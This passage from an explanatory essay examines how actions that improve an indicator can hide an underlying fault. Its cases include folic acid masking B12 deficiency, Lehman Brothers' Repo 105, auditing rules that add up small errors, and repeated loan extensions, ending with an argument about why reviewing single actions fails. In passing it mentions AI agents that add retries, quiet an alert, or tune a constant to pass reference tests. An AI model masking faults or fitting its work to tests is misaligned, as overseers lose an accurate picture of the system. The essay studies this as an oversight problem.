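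Wald and colleagues blame the 1 mg limit for much of that reluctance. Fortified flour might add about 0.2 mg a day to the average diet, which would push roughly one person in six over the limit after allowing for the body's better absorption of folic acid. They argue that "withholding a benefit is itself a harm" and that committees have given more weight to a hypothetical danger than to a proven benefit.

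The evidence on masking at these low doses supports them. EFSA found no new evidence that up to 1 mg a day delays the diagnosis of B12 deficiency. In the United States, B12 deficiency without anaemia did not become more common after fortification, according to *Biological, dietetic and pharmacological properties of vitamin B9*. In *Folate status shows no relationship with vitamin B12*, Koulman, Woolley and Jones (2025) found no link between folate and vitamin B12 in 47,240 British blood samples. They note that Britain had already decided to require folic acid in non-wholemeal flour by the end of 2026.

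### Watching a second sign

When doctors know that a treatment makes a sign less informative, they can often keep the treatment and watch something else. For a sedated patient on oxygen, Sinai EM suggests frequent checks and a monitor that measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. The monitor tracks the figures in the second column of the oxygen table, which depend on how much the patient breathes and are the same on room air and on 30% oxygen. The oximeter is still useful because it shows whether the patient is getting enough oxygen, but it no longer gives an early warning that breathing is failing.

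In the study by McIvor and colleagues, sputum eosinophil counts also rose before flare-ups, whether patients were taking salmeterol or placebo. The counts therefore gave a warning that the diaries and blowing tests missed, even when no drug was masking the symptoms.

For B12 deficiency, doctors now measure the vitamin itself, or substances that build up without it, instead of waiting for anaemia. Wald and colleagues consider masking an outdated idea for this reason. But one of these substances, homocysteine, can mislead because the body also needs folate to clear it, so folic acid can lower the reading while the B12 deficiency remains. In Carter and colleagues' trial, average homocysteine fell from 14.6 to 11.2 in the folic acid group, although the difference from placebo was not statistically clear. Methylmalonic acid, which also builds up without B12, hardly changed. That makes it the better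 second sign for someone taking folic acid, provided their kidneys work normally, since kidney disease raises it too.

A direct test helps only if a doctor orders it, and Brantigan's wife saw several doctors before anyone found her deficiency. Miller and colleagues advise doctors never to rely on anaemia alone. They recommend screening people who are likely to be short of B12, including those over 60, vegans and people taking metformin or drugs that reduce stomach acid, particularly if they also take folic acid.

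## Lehman Brothers and the Repo 105 transactions

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. Unlike the doctors who gave folic acid or oxygen, who were not trying to hide anything, its staff had deliberately lowered a figure that outsiders used to judge the bank's debt. They used a transaction they called Repo 105, which took tens of billions of dollars of securities off the bank's books for about a week around the end of each quarter.

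The bankruptcy court appointed Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to investigate Lehman's collapse and identify possible legal claims. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), he reconstructed Lehman's use of Repo 105 from e-mails, internal balance sheets and interviews. The underlying fault, which Repo 105 did not correct, was that Lehman had borrowed too much for its capital and had put much of the money into property and corporate loans that it could no longer sell without large losses.

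### Repos, leverage and the last day of the quarter

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a loan in the form of a sale. A bank sells securities, such as government bonds, for cash and promises to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price, with the difference serving as interest. Lenders usually want securities worth a little more than the cash, and in Lehman's ordinary repos the margin was about 2%. Large investment banks borrow this way every day, and the practice is legitimate.

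Leverage is a bank's assets divided by its equity, which is what shareholders would have left if the bank paid all its debts. A bank with $500 billion in assets and $20 billion in equity has a leverage of 25, and would lose all its equity if its assets fell 4% in value. Lehman preferred to quote *net leverage*, which excludes some assets, such as securities it held as collateral for loans it had made.

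From mid-2007, investors and credit rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. In June 2008, a Lehman executive estimated that a one-step downgrade of the bank's credit rating would require it to hand over another $1.7 billion in collateral.

A balance sheet shows what a company owns and owes on one day, and Lehman published one for the last day of each quarter. *A Few Words on Lehman* (The Baseline Scenario, 2010) explains that the bank sold securities just before that day and promised to buy them back early in the next quarter.

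### One transaction, step by step

Suppose an invented bank has the $500 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity mentioned above. It hands over securities worth $42 billion shortly before the quarter ends, receives $40 billion in cash, and promises to buy the securities back a week later for $40 billion plus interest. Because the securities are worth 105% of the cash, the bank records a sale instead of a loan. It also records a $2 billion asset for its right to buy back $42 billion of securities for $40 billion.

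The bank then uses the cash to repay other debts. After the quarter has closed, it borrows $40 billion again and buys the securities back. Leaving out the interest, its books look like this, in billions of dollars:

| Stage | Securities | Cash | Buy-back right | Recorded debts | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 490 | 10 | 0 | 480 | 20 | 25 |
| After the "sale" | 448 | 50 | 2 | 480 | 20 | 25 |
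| After repaying other debts (quarter-end) | 448 | 10 | 2 | 440 | 20 | 23 |
| After buying the securities back | 490 | 10 | 0 | 480 | 20 | 25 |

The "sale" alone doesn't change leverage, because cash replaces the securities. Leverage falls when the bank repays other debts with the cash, because it has not recorded the $40 billion it must soon pay to get the securities back. With an ordinary repo, the securities would have stayed on the books and the new loan would have replaced the old debts, so leverage would have stayed at 25.

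### Why 105% made it a sale

Under the American accounting standard of the time, SFAS 140, a company could book a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. One way to keep control was to hold enough cash to pay substantially all of the cost of identical replacements, in case the other party failed to return the originals. The standard indicated that cash worth 98% of the securities was clearly enough.

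In an ordinary repo, Lehman received $100 for about $102 of securities, or about 98% of their value. In a Repo 105, it received $100 for $105 of securities, or about 95%. Lehman reasoned that this was not enough cash to replace substantially all of the securities, so it had given up control of them and made a sale. For shares, it used a margin of 8% and called the transaction Repo 108. The totals below include both. Valukas found that the lenders usually had not asked for the larger margin, and that Lehman offered it so that it could record a sale.

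The standard also required a true sale in law, which put the securities beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors. Lehman could not get an American law firm to give an opinion that the transfers were true sales. Linklaters, a London firm, gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary for that subsidiary's sole benefit. To use Repo 105, Lehman's American businesses first transferred their securities to the London subsidiary through an internal repo. About $14.9 billion of the $49.1 billion in Repo 105 transactions outstanding at the end of February 2008 had come from these American businesses.

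### The last three quarter-ends

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | With ordinary repos |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

These figures, which Valukas calculated from Lehman's accounts and internal records, also show that the improvement Lehman advertised that spring was real. Reported net leverage fell by 3.3 points between February and May, and it would have fallen by 3.4 if Lehman had used ordinary repos. Repo 105 hid the level of debt at both dates but had almost no effect on the change between them.

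The longer trend looks worse. In November 2006, Lehman needed $24.5 billion of Repo 105 to lower its net leverage by 1.3 points. Eighteen months later, it used twice as much to lower it by 1.8 points. Like the online shop's retries, this was compensation effort. It rose as the bank's position got worse, but only people inside Lehman could see it.

### What the staff said it was for

Almost everyone Valukas asked agreed that the purpose of Repo 105 was to shrink the balance sheet at quarter-end. Martin Kelly, who became the bank's financial controller in December 2007, said that "there was no substance to the transactions" and that the bank's reputation would suffer if they became known. He took these concerns to two successive chief financial officers. Bart McDade, who later became president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an e-mail.

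An internal proposal from February 2007 warned that selling large property and mortgage positions before the quarter ended would mean heavy losses, and recommended more Repo 105 to avoid them. Selling those assets would have reduced the fault, but the proposal offered masking it as the cheaper alternative. Repo 105 could not remove the troubled assets themselves because the rules called for securities that were easy to sell, so Lehman mostly used government bonds and similar holdings.

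The transactions also raised cash, as a few witnesses said, but Lehman could have raised the same cash at lower cost, with the same securities and from largely the same lenders. One day before the February 2008 quarter-end, a division head asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions, through Repo 105 or real sales, and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

The staff knew what the programme did, but they may not all have thought it was wrong. In May 2008 Australia's central bank asked why Lehman wanted to do these deals. One employee suggested giving a vague answer, because "the more people that know the truth, the more dodgy it can be". A colleague replied that what they were doing was "perfectly legal". Masking with intent requires only that people mean to change the indicator without repairing the fault, and both employees could have agreed that they were doing that.

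McDade had the limit for the August quarter-end cut to $25 billion, and staff wrote in internal e-mails that they expected the programme to stop altogether in the following quarter. The head of the fixed-income division replied that its government bond business could not survive at the new levels, which shows how much the bank had come to rely on the programme. Lehman went bankrupt before anyone could see what its accounts would look like without Repo 105.

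### How defensible each transaction was

Someone reviewing a single Repo 105 would have found much of it in order. The securities were sound, the contract was standard, a respected law firm had given its opinion, and a written policy covered the accounting treatment. A former head of the desk that arranged the deals recalled that Lehman had discussed the idea with its outside auditor before adopting it.

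Even so, the arrangement had weak points. The legal opinion did not mention American accounting rules, yet Lehman was using it for securities that its American businesses owned. A reviewer could also have discovered the purpose from one transaction by asking why the bank was offering more collateral than the lender wanted and often paying more interest. Once a cheaper ordinary repo was available, a Repo 105 had no obvious benefit apart from its effect on the indicator, unlike most of the masking actions in medicine and software.

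The auditor, Ernst & Young, examined parts of the programme. Its working papers from mid-2008 show that it reviewed the value of the buy-back rights, the $2 billion item in the invented example. It could have checked that value accurately without asking about the missing $40 billion.

Valukas did not decide whether the accounting complied with SFAS 140, and argued that the main problem was disclosure whether or not it did. Lehman said in its published accounts that it treated repos as loans. It did not mention that it booked some as sales, or that it would have to pay tens of billions of dollars within days to get the securities back. Kelly said that someone could read the quarterly and annual reports from cover to cover and learn nothing about the programme. The lawyer who advised Lehman on those reports did not know about it.

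Lehman had its own threshold for materiality, which makes it easier than usual to judge whether the omission was material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. When deciding whether to reopen a closed balance sheet, Lehman counted as material any item or group of items that changed net leverage by 0.1, typically $1.8 billion. Repo 105 changed net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9. Ernst & Young's lead partner on the account told Valukas that the threshold was Lehman's and that the auditor had no fixed rule of its own for balance sheets.

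The rating agencies didn't know about the programme. An analyst at Fitch said that the amounts would have been material and that the practice "sounded like fraud". Standard & Poor's lead analyst and Moody's analyst would both have wanted to know about it, though the latter said that net leverage had little influence on Moody's ratings. One Lehman executive considered the matter irrelevant because the securities were easy to sell and the bank's risk was the same either way. This is a fair point about the securities but doesn't answer the objection about the debt. Marketplace's *Lehman execs manipulated data* (2010) quotes Christopher Whalen, an outside analyst, as saying that the net effect was to hide it.

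### Timing and volume

The strongest evidence of purpose, apart from the e-mails, is a list of dates. Lehman's internal balance sheets recorded how much Repo 105 was outstanding on particular days in 2008:

| Date | Outstanding |
|---|---|
| 22 February | $31.0 billion |
| 28 February | $40.0 billion |
| 29 February (quarter-end) | $49.1 billion |
| 13 March | $26.2 billion |
| 30 April | $24.7 billion |
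| 13 May | $25.3 billion |
| 28 May | $43.1 billion |
| 30 May (last working day of the quarter) | $50.4 billion |
| 15 July | $16.8 billion |

A bank that used Repo 105 because it needed cash would have no reason to borrow twice as much on the last day of every quarter. Lehman's ordinary repos fell sharply at the same times, as one would expect if it was replacing loans that appeared on the balance sheet with loans that didn't.

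Senior managers understood that the pattern would look bad. They had set two guidelines: the amount at the end of a month should not exceed 120% of the daily average, and the amount during the month should stay at about 80% of the month-end figure. The former controller Ed Grieb, who helped write these rules, said they were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. Valukas saw no reason for them except to keep the transactions from attracting attention. Whatever their purpose, the rules gave Lehman a test for quarter-end spikes, and it broke the 120% guideline at every quarter-end after the first quarter of 2006.

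Outsiders did not have these figures. On a call in June 2008, someone asked whether the sales that had shrunk the balance sheet were spread evenly through the quarter or concentrated at one end. Ian Lowitt, the new chief financial officer, answered that they "were spread over the whole quarter", although Lehman's use of Repo 105 had doubled during May.

### What an average would have shown

Suppose the invented bank had to publish its average leverage over a 90-day quarter and kept its $40 billion Repo 105 in place for eight days. The transaction would lower its average assets by $40 billion × 8/90, or about $3.6 billion, and its average leverage from 25 to 24.8. Its quarter-end leverage would still be 23, and a reader who saw both figures would want to know why they differed. To bring the average down to 23 as well, the bank would have to keep the transaction in place all quarter and pay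 the extra cost every day. Lehman would have struggled to do that at $50 billion, since only a handful of lenders would take part.

A check on an unannounced date works for a similar reason. A day picked at random has about a 9% chance of falling within those eight days, and the bank can't arrange its books for a date it doesn't know. Standard & Poor's, by contrast, tracked Lehman's leverage only at quarter-end.

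These timing checks would have exposed the quarter-end increase, but not the roughly $25 billion of Repo 105 that Lehman also kept in place mid-quarter. Because Lehman booked those transactions as sales, they would have been missing from an average too. Exposing them required disclosure or a different accounting rule. If the amount at the end of May had been the same as on 30 April, with everything else unchanged, reported net leverage would have been about 13.0, roughly halfway between the published 12.1 and the 13.9 that Valukas calculated.

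### Claims and rule changes

Valukas concluded that the evidence was enough to support claims of breach of duty against the former chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three former chief financial officers, and a claim of malpractice against Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young. The malpractice claim was based partly on the auditor not telling the board's audit committee about the Repo 105 activity.

None of this led to a trial. Former Lehman executives and directors settled with investors in 2011 for $90 million, which their insurers paid. Ernst & Young agreed in 2013 to pay investors $99 million, and in 2015 it paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought no charges against the executives. The settlements did not determine whether the accounting had been correct under the old standard.

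In 2011 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, removed the test that Repo 105 relied on. A company's ability to pay for replacement securities no longer affects whether it has kept control of the originals, so a bank can't turn a repo into a sale just by offering more collateral.

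## Audit and banking rules that count small changes together

Repo 105 got past Lehman's auditor even though auditors already had rules for small items that mislead only in combination. Under these rules, auditors must add up the errors they find within one set of accounts and from one year to the next. European banking law applies similar trajectory-level oversight to struggling borrowers' loans. A bank that repeatedly grants relief on the same loan may have to report it as a bad loan again.

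### Errors too small to matter alone

Every large company's accounts contain some errors, and correcting them all would cost more than it was worth. Auditors therefore ask whether an error is material, meaning that it would matter to readers of the accounts. By 1999, many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that errors below 5% were immaterial. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the accounts of listed American companies, issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* because more companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. The bulletin treats 5% as only a starting point, since a smaller error can still turn a reported loss into a profit or earn a manager a bonus.

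Suppose an auditor finds ten errors that each overstate profit by 1%. Each one passes a 5% test, but together they overstate profit by 10%. Two standards deal with this in nearly the same way: the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, which applies to audits of American listed companies, and the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British edition of an international standard. Both require auditors to list every error they find, except clearly trivial ones, and to judge the errors separately and together. A "clearly trivial" error is much smaller than one that is merely immaterial. Under the American standard, errors left off the list must be too small to add up to anything material, even allowing for errors the auditor has missed.

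The list also includes estimates of errors that nobody has found. If an auditor checks $1 million of a company's $20 million in invoices and finds that they are $5,000 too high, the simplest projection is a $100,000 error across all the invoices, and the $100,000 goes on the list.

The running total can change the audit while it is under way. If errors of 50 would be material and the auditor has found 45, undiscovered errors of 5 would make the accounts misleading. The auditor must then do more work or get the company to correct some of the errors.

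The FRC also requires auditors to ask managers to correct every error on the list and, if they refuse, to find out why. Auditors report the remaining errors to the company's board and ask for a written statement that those errors are immaterial, individually and in total. Nobody asked the engineer who approved the online shop's retries for a statement about all the changes together.

### An error of 20 a year

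Adding up one year's errors can still miss an error that recurs every year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records $20 too much in expenses each year for costs it doesn't owe. Each $20 also adds to a liability on its balance sheet, which is $100 too high after five years.

Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. The *rollover* method looks at the error in this year's profit. The *iron curtain* method looks at the error in the balance sheet at the end of the year, whenever it arose. If E(t) is the balance sheet error at the end of year t, then:

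rollover error = E(t) − E(t−1)

iron curtain error = E(t)

The bulletin does not set a threshold. If errors above $50 are material, the two methods give these results:

| Year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| 2 | 20, passes | 40, passes |
| 3 | 20, passes | 60, fails |
| 4 | 20, passes | 80, fails |
| 5, if the error continues | 20, passes | 100, fails |
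| 5, if the company removes the error | 80, fails | 0, passes |

A company that used only the rollover method could let the error grow forever. It would have caught the error in year 3 if it had used the iron curtain method.

The last row shows where the iron curtain method fails. In year 5, the company adds no new error and removes the $80 excess liability left over from earlier years. Its balance sheet is now right, so this method finds no error. But the company removes the liability by recording $80 less in expenses, which makes that year's profit $80 too high. A company could use such a correction to hide a bad year.

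The SEC therefore tells companies to use both methods and to adjust their accounts if either shows a material error. Applied to the online shop, the rollover method would count the retries each change adds, and the iron curtain method would count the retries the shop now depends on.

An accumulated error also becomes harder to correct. The SEC's staff knew of companies whose errors had grown so large that correcting them in a single year would have materially distorted that year's profit. Some of these companies had concluded that the error should stay on the balance sheet "into perpetuity". Under the bulletin, they should instead correct the figures for the earlier years, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years. When the bulletin took effect, companies that had properly applied one of the methods could correct old errors through that year's opening balances without reissuing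 past accounts, provided they disclosed how and when each error arose.

The FRC is less strict on this point. Its standard requires auditors to consider errors left over from earlier years but allows different ways of measuring them, so it does not rule out relying on one method.

### Netting and one-sided estimates

A total can also mislead if errors cancel out. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $60, its profit is correct but its business looks bigger than it is. Under the American and British rules, a material error in revenue stays material even if an error in expenses cancels its effect on profit. The FRC allows some offsetting within a single account, after the auditor has considered whether more errors might be hidden there. The PCAOB warns about managers who respond to an auditor's list of errors by finding new corrections that offset them. The auditor then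 has to find out why nobody noticed the new errors before.

Estimates are harder to deal with because a company can mislead readers without making an error. Suppose its accounts depend on five estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. For each one, the evidence supports any figure within $10 of the best estimate. The company always chooses a figure $8 from the best estimate, in the direction that raises profit. All five figures are reasonable, so the auditor lists no errors, but profit is $40 higher than it would be with the best estimates.

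The PCAOB's standard separately covers estimates that are individually reasonable but all push profit the same way. The auditor must then consider whether management is biased. The auditor must also look for estimates that were at one end of the reasonable range last year and are at the other end now, since managers can use such swings to offset a good or bad year. Of the auditing rules described here, this standard comes closest to addressing the problem of locally defensible actions, because it requires auditors to look for a pattern among choices they would accept individually.

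### When extending a loan makes sense

Some of the most important estimates in a bank's accounts concern loans that borrowers may not repay. American loans on offices, shops and other commercial property usually come due while the borrower still owes much of the money. The borrower then has to sell the building or find a new loan. If neither is possible, the bank can take the building or extend the loan.

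Glancy (2026), in *Pretend or Amend?*, models this choice. Glancy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assumes that foreclosure costs 24% of a building's value and that having to sell immediately lowers the expected price by 7.5%. Here are two invented buildings, each with a $10 million loan that has just come due:

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after running costs | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |
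| Value if the owner has time to sell | $12 million | $7 million |
| Best offer this month | $9.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Bank's recovery from foreclosure | $9.1 million | $5.3 million |

Extending the first loan by a year is probably right for everyone. The owner gets time to find a proper buyer, and the bank gets all its money back instead of losing $0.9 million.

The second owner is insolvent on this loan, and waiting will help only if the building's value recovers. Extending the loan lets the bank avoid recording a $4.7 million loss. If the building loses 5% of its value each year and the bank grants four one-year extensions, the loss from foreclosure grows to $5.7 million. It could grow faster, because an owner who expects to lose a building has little reason to maintain it. But the loan never defaults in those four years, so the bank's default rate stays low. Each year, a loan officer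 can reasonably argue that the market may recover.

According to Glancy, the terms of an extension help show which kind it is. A bank can make the owner of building A repay part of the loan in return for more time, because the building is worth keeping. The owner of building B would rather walk away than put in more money, so a bank trying to avoid a default has to offer easy terms. A useful measure is the *debt yield*, the building's income divided by the loan, which is 9% for building A and 5% for building B. A low debt yield combined with easy terms is a warning sign, even on a first extension.

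### Evidence from Japan and the United States

*Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2005), the best-known study of banks hiding losses in this way, found that Japanese companies in poor financial condition were more likely than others to receive additional bank credit. Troubled banks had a reason to lend to them, because a borrower's failure would have forced the bank to record a loss. The practice was more common among banks whose reported capital was close to the legal minimum. NBER's *The Misallocation Of Credit In Japan* (2003), which summarises an earlier version of the study, describes the practice as widespread. Peek and Rosengren considered it an important factor in Japan's long economic stagnation.

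Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, looked for the same behaviour in commercial real estate (CRE) lending by 22 large American banks. After the pandemic, remote work lowered the value of many offices, and rising interest rates lowered the value of the banks' bonds. The study, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers pre-pandemic loans during 2022 and 2023. It counts a loan as distressed if the property earns less than when the bank made the loan. Crosignani and Prazad compared loans on the same type of property in the same postal area and quarter, and adjusted for the property's income and the loan's interest rate.

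They then compared banks with weak capital (at the 75th percentile of their measure of weakness) with stronger ones (at the 25th):

| Distressed loans | Average | Difference at weaker banks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default, as estimated by the bank | 4.8% | 0.9 points lower |
| Actual defaults | 1.8% | 0.5 points lower |
| Extensions | 2.2% | 0.2 points higher |

Weaker banks were more optimistic than stronger banks about similar loans, extended them a little more often and reported fewer defaults. The pattern also appeared in the banks' own estimates when a weak and a strong bank had lent to the same property company, which makes safer borrowers a less likely explanation. It did not appear in data from 2016 to 2019.

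The effect on extensions is small, about one extra extension per quarter for every 500 distressed loans. The definition of distress also covers almost a third of the loan records, so it must include many owners who could still pay.

In the 2024 version of *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, Crosignani and Prazad estimated that the practice had reduced new commercial property lending by about 5%. They also calculated that loans due within three years had reached 27% of the banks' capital, up 11 percentage points in three years. A June 2026 revision keeps the main conclusion, but its abstract no longer includes these figures.

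Glancy used the same kind of data, up to the end of 2025, but concluded that banks' loan extensions did not look like an attempt to hide losses after several banks failed in spring 2023. Such an attempt would likely have produced more extensions, especially of weak loans, with easier terms and worse repayment afterwards. Banks extended slightly under half of maturing loans by value, compared with about 45% before the pandemic, and loans with a low debt yield became 7 percentage points less likely to be extended. Borrowers who received extensions repaid 2.5 percentage points more of the balance than before, and their loans later performed slightly better than earlier extended loans had. The one possible exception was large offices, where extensions rose by an estimated 3 percentage points, though the estimate could not rule out no change.

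Both studies could be right, because Crosignani and Prazad measured the difference between weak and strong banks, while Glancy mainly measured the total. A few weak banks may have hidden losses without much effect on the overall figures. However, Glancy also compared banks by capital and found no sign that weaker ones had become more lenient, though this is a rough test with so few banks. Most extensions by large American banks seem likely to have been like the one for building A. Neither dataset covers small banks, so the question remains open for them.

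### The European rule on renewed relief

In 2019 EU lawmakers added a rule on repeated relief for borrowers to the Capital Requirements Regulation, the main EU law on how much capital banks must hold. Under Article 47a, a loan is *non-performing* if, roughly, the borrower is more than 90 days late or is unlikely to repay in full. *Forbearance* means a concession, such as an extension, to a borrower who is in financial difficulty or about to be.

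As adopted in 2019, the article makes a bank wait at least a year after granting forbearance on a non-performing loan before it can report the loan as performing again. The loan then enters a probation period of at least two years. If the bank grants further forbearance during probation, or the borrower falls more than 30 days behind, the loan becomes non-performing again.

Suppose building B is in Europe, and the bank reports the loan as non-performing and extends it in January 2024. The bank might persuade itself that the owner can now pay and report the loan as performing in January 2025. The loan would then be on probation until at least January 2027. If the bank grants another extension in January 2026 because the owner is struggling again, it must go back to reporting the loan as non-performing, even if that extension looks sensible by itself.

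The bank may still extend the loan, and sometimes it should. But a second extension now worsens the indicator, so the bank can no longer use one to make the loan look healthy.

The main weakness is that a bank may never trigger this rule if it is too optimistic about a borrower from the beginning. Probation applies only to loans the bank has already reported as non-performing, and an extension counts as forbearance only if the borrower is in difficulty or close to it. Crosignani and Prazad found this kind of optimism about borrowers at weaker American banks.

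### Units, records and thresholds

Overseers need a common unit to count small changes together. Auditors can usually use money, but the FRC acknowledges that some errors, such as a misleading description of a risk, cannot be added up. Auditors have to judge the combined effect of such errors. The EU rule counts concessions, so a one-month delay and a five-year extension have the same effect on a loan's status.

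A poorly chosen unit can make a limit useless. If supervisors limited the number of extensions regardless of the borrower's condition, they would restrict nearly half of all maturing property loans at large American banks, including many like building A's. The online shop's retries, longer timeout and quieter alert have no obvious common unit, so anyone setting a combined limit on an AI agent's changes would have to find one.

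Counting small changes together also requires a record that lasts from one review to the next, and the count can include only what someone has entered in that record. Both SEC bulletins were in force when Lehman was using Repo 105, but its auditor had not treated those transactions as errors, so they were not recorded for the count.

Finally, overseers need to set the threshold before they know the total, or they can choose one that lets the total pass. The FRC makes auditors document the amount below which they ignore errors. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who lowers the materiality level during the audit must judge the remaining errors against the lower figure. But managers who know the threshold in advance can aim to stay just below it. The SEC's staff believe investors would care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by just less than the threshold, and warn that intentional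 misstatements can be illegal even when they are immaterial.

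## What the cases share and why review of single actions fails

The rules for accounting errors and troubled loans work because somebody adds up items that other people have approved one at a time, which nobody did in most of the earlier cases. The table compares those cases, including one in which surgeons feared masking but trials found little sign of it.

| Case | Fault | Indicator | Masking actions | Who reviewed them | Intent to hide | What exposed the fault |
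|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (invented) | Unknown defect in the pricing component | Errors customers see | Retries, longer timeout, stored prices, quieter alert | An engineer, one change at a time | None | Nothing yet, though the attempt count would |
| Kubernetes bug | Caller can't tell a harmless error from a harmful one | The reported error | Patches that suppress the error | An engineer comparing patches | None known | Comparison with the human fix |
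| CLAX-PT constant | Wrong damping formula | Agreement with nine reference outputs | A constant set to 0.27 | Reference tests, then a physicist | None known | Setting the constant to zero and checking the reference code |
| Prescribing cascade | Side effect of a first drug | The symptom it causes | A second drug | Prescribers and pharmacists | None | Stopping or replacing the first drug |
| Folic acid | Lack of vitamin B12 | Anaemia | Folic acid | Treating doctors | None | Nerve damage |
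| Oxygen during sedation | Failing breathing | Oximeter reading | Extra oxygen | Doctors and nurses | None | A carbon dioxide monitor |
| Salmeterol with less steroid | Inflamed airways | Symptoms and blowing tests | Salmeterol | Researchers | None | Cell counts in sputum |
| Opioids for abdominal pain (feared) | Appendicitis, for example | Pain on examination | An opioid | Surgeons | None | Masking not confirmed: no significant rise in wrong decisions |
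| Repo 105 | Too much debt for the bank's capital | Quarter-end net leverage | Loans booked as sales | Auditor and law firm | Deliberate | Bankruptcy and the court's examiner |
| Extended property loans | Borrower can't repay | Default rate | Repeated extensions | Loan officers | Disputed | Comparison of weak and strong banks |

### Symptoms, detectors and labels

These actions hide faults in different ways. Retries, folic acid and extra oxygen do so by relieving a symptom. They do some good, so reviewers are right to consider what would be lost by refusing them.

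The shop's quieter alert and the suppressed Kubernetes error both weaken a detector and mainly change what people find out. Such changes are usually easy to undo and fairly easy to look for, since a team can list every edit that made an alarm, test or log less sensitive.

Lehman relabelled its fault by recording loans as sales. A bank does something similar when it extends a hopeless loan and still calls it performing. A relabelled fault can stay in plain view. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) gives the example of the American space shuttle, which was sometimes struck by foam that broke off its external fuel tank. Under pressure from tight launch schedules and budget cuts, NASA gradually came to treat these strikes as a maintenance issue instead of a risk to the flight, which let staff clear them through a simpler process. This was one of tens of thousands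 of decisions between flights, and it could seem quite rational to the people making it. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew.

What the person taking the action knows also matters. Lehman's staff could have explained the purpose of Repo 105 to anyone who asked, and the CLAX-PT agent answered correctly when Nguyen asked about the constant. But few of the doctors who gave veterans a diuretic for swollen legs had recorded any suspicion that the nerve pain drug was the cause. If the others did not suspect it, their answers would have been honest but unhelpful.

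The two drugs often came from different clinicians, so someone who read everything one of them did that year might never see both prescriptions. When several people act on the same system, the useful record is of what was done to the patient or component, rather than what any one person did.

### Whether there is one fault to find

Many safety researchers would object to the word "fault" because it suggests that each case has a single hidden defect. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician, calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He argues that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have so many defences that an accident needs several small failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this view to software outages, and suggests that engineers settle on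 one cause partly because they are uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want the investigation to end.

Dekker and colleagues go further and argue that investigators construct causes by choosing where to stop. In one of their examples, an airliner's crew at Taipei chose a closed runway, and a taxiway light that should have guided them had burnt out. One investigator could stop at the light, while another could ask why international rules on airport design didn't apply there and trace the answer back to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations. Dekker and colleagues see no objective way to choose between such accounts. They also note that an accident can happen while everybody follows their local rules and nothing looks abnormal, which is close to the pattern in the table.

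*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) defends the search for causes. It discusses James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when several barriers fail together. Each failure is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it. Hopkins accepts that every accident has endlessly many such causes, including the injured worker's decision not to stay at home that day, and recommends looking for the ones that somebody can control. He considers hindsight unfair when investigators use it to assign blame, but helpful when they want to prevent the next accident, because it shows them what the people involved could not see.

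Cook and Hopkins disagree less than their language suggests, since both describe causes that are necessary but not sufficient. Hopkins's version is enough for masking if a fault means a but-for cause of the symptom that somebody could repair. There may be several such faults. If someone repairs the shop's pricing component, removes the retries and still sees failures on 5% of calls, there was a second fault, and nobody has to decide which of the two was the root cause. This definition fits Lehman less neatly than the shop, because "too much debt" sums up years of separate decisions.

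Cook also argues that complex systems always contain flaws and keep running because people and redundant parts make up for them. A rule against every masking action would therefore stop most useful work. Cook also warns that changes meant to reduce frequent, minor failures can create rare, serious ones. For example, a database that relies on a cache may be unable to handle the load when the cache fails. People may make many more changes before one of these rare failures happens, which makes it hard to tell what each change contributed.

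### The same evidence in two worlds

Suppose the shop's agent asks to raise the retry limit. In one world, the network occasionally drops a message and nothing needs repair. In the other, the pricing component has a memory leak that is getting worse. The case against per-action review runs as follows:

1. The same change is right in the first world and masks a fault in the second.
2. The reviewer sees nearly the same evidence in both: a small edit, passing tests and an error rate that has gone down.
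3. A decision can depend only on the evidence, so the reviewer will approve the change about equally often in both worlds.
4. Harmless noise is much more common than a masked fault, so approving is the better policy.
5. The next review starts from the beginning, without the slight suspicion that the last one should have left.

A fault can therefore survive any number of approvals, even if each was the best decision on the evidence at the time. Because this can happen without anyone being careless, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much.

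The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a reviewer who looked up the component's own failure rate would see very different figures in the two worlds. That is a good reason to show reviewers the rate, but they would then be looking beyond the action and its immediate context. The fifth premise is also extreme, since an engineer who approved two retries last month may well remember them when the agent asks for two more. Memory is a weaker safeguard when changes come quickly or go to different reviewers.

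### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that 2% of components have a masked fault, and that an action like the shop's is 1.3 times as likely when there is one. Statisticians call the 1.3 a *likelihood ratio*. Evidence multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. After n independent actions:

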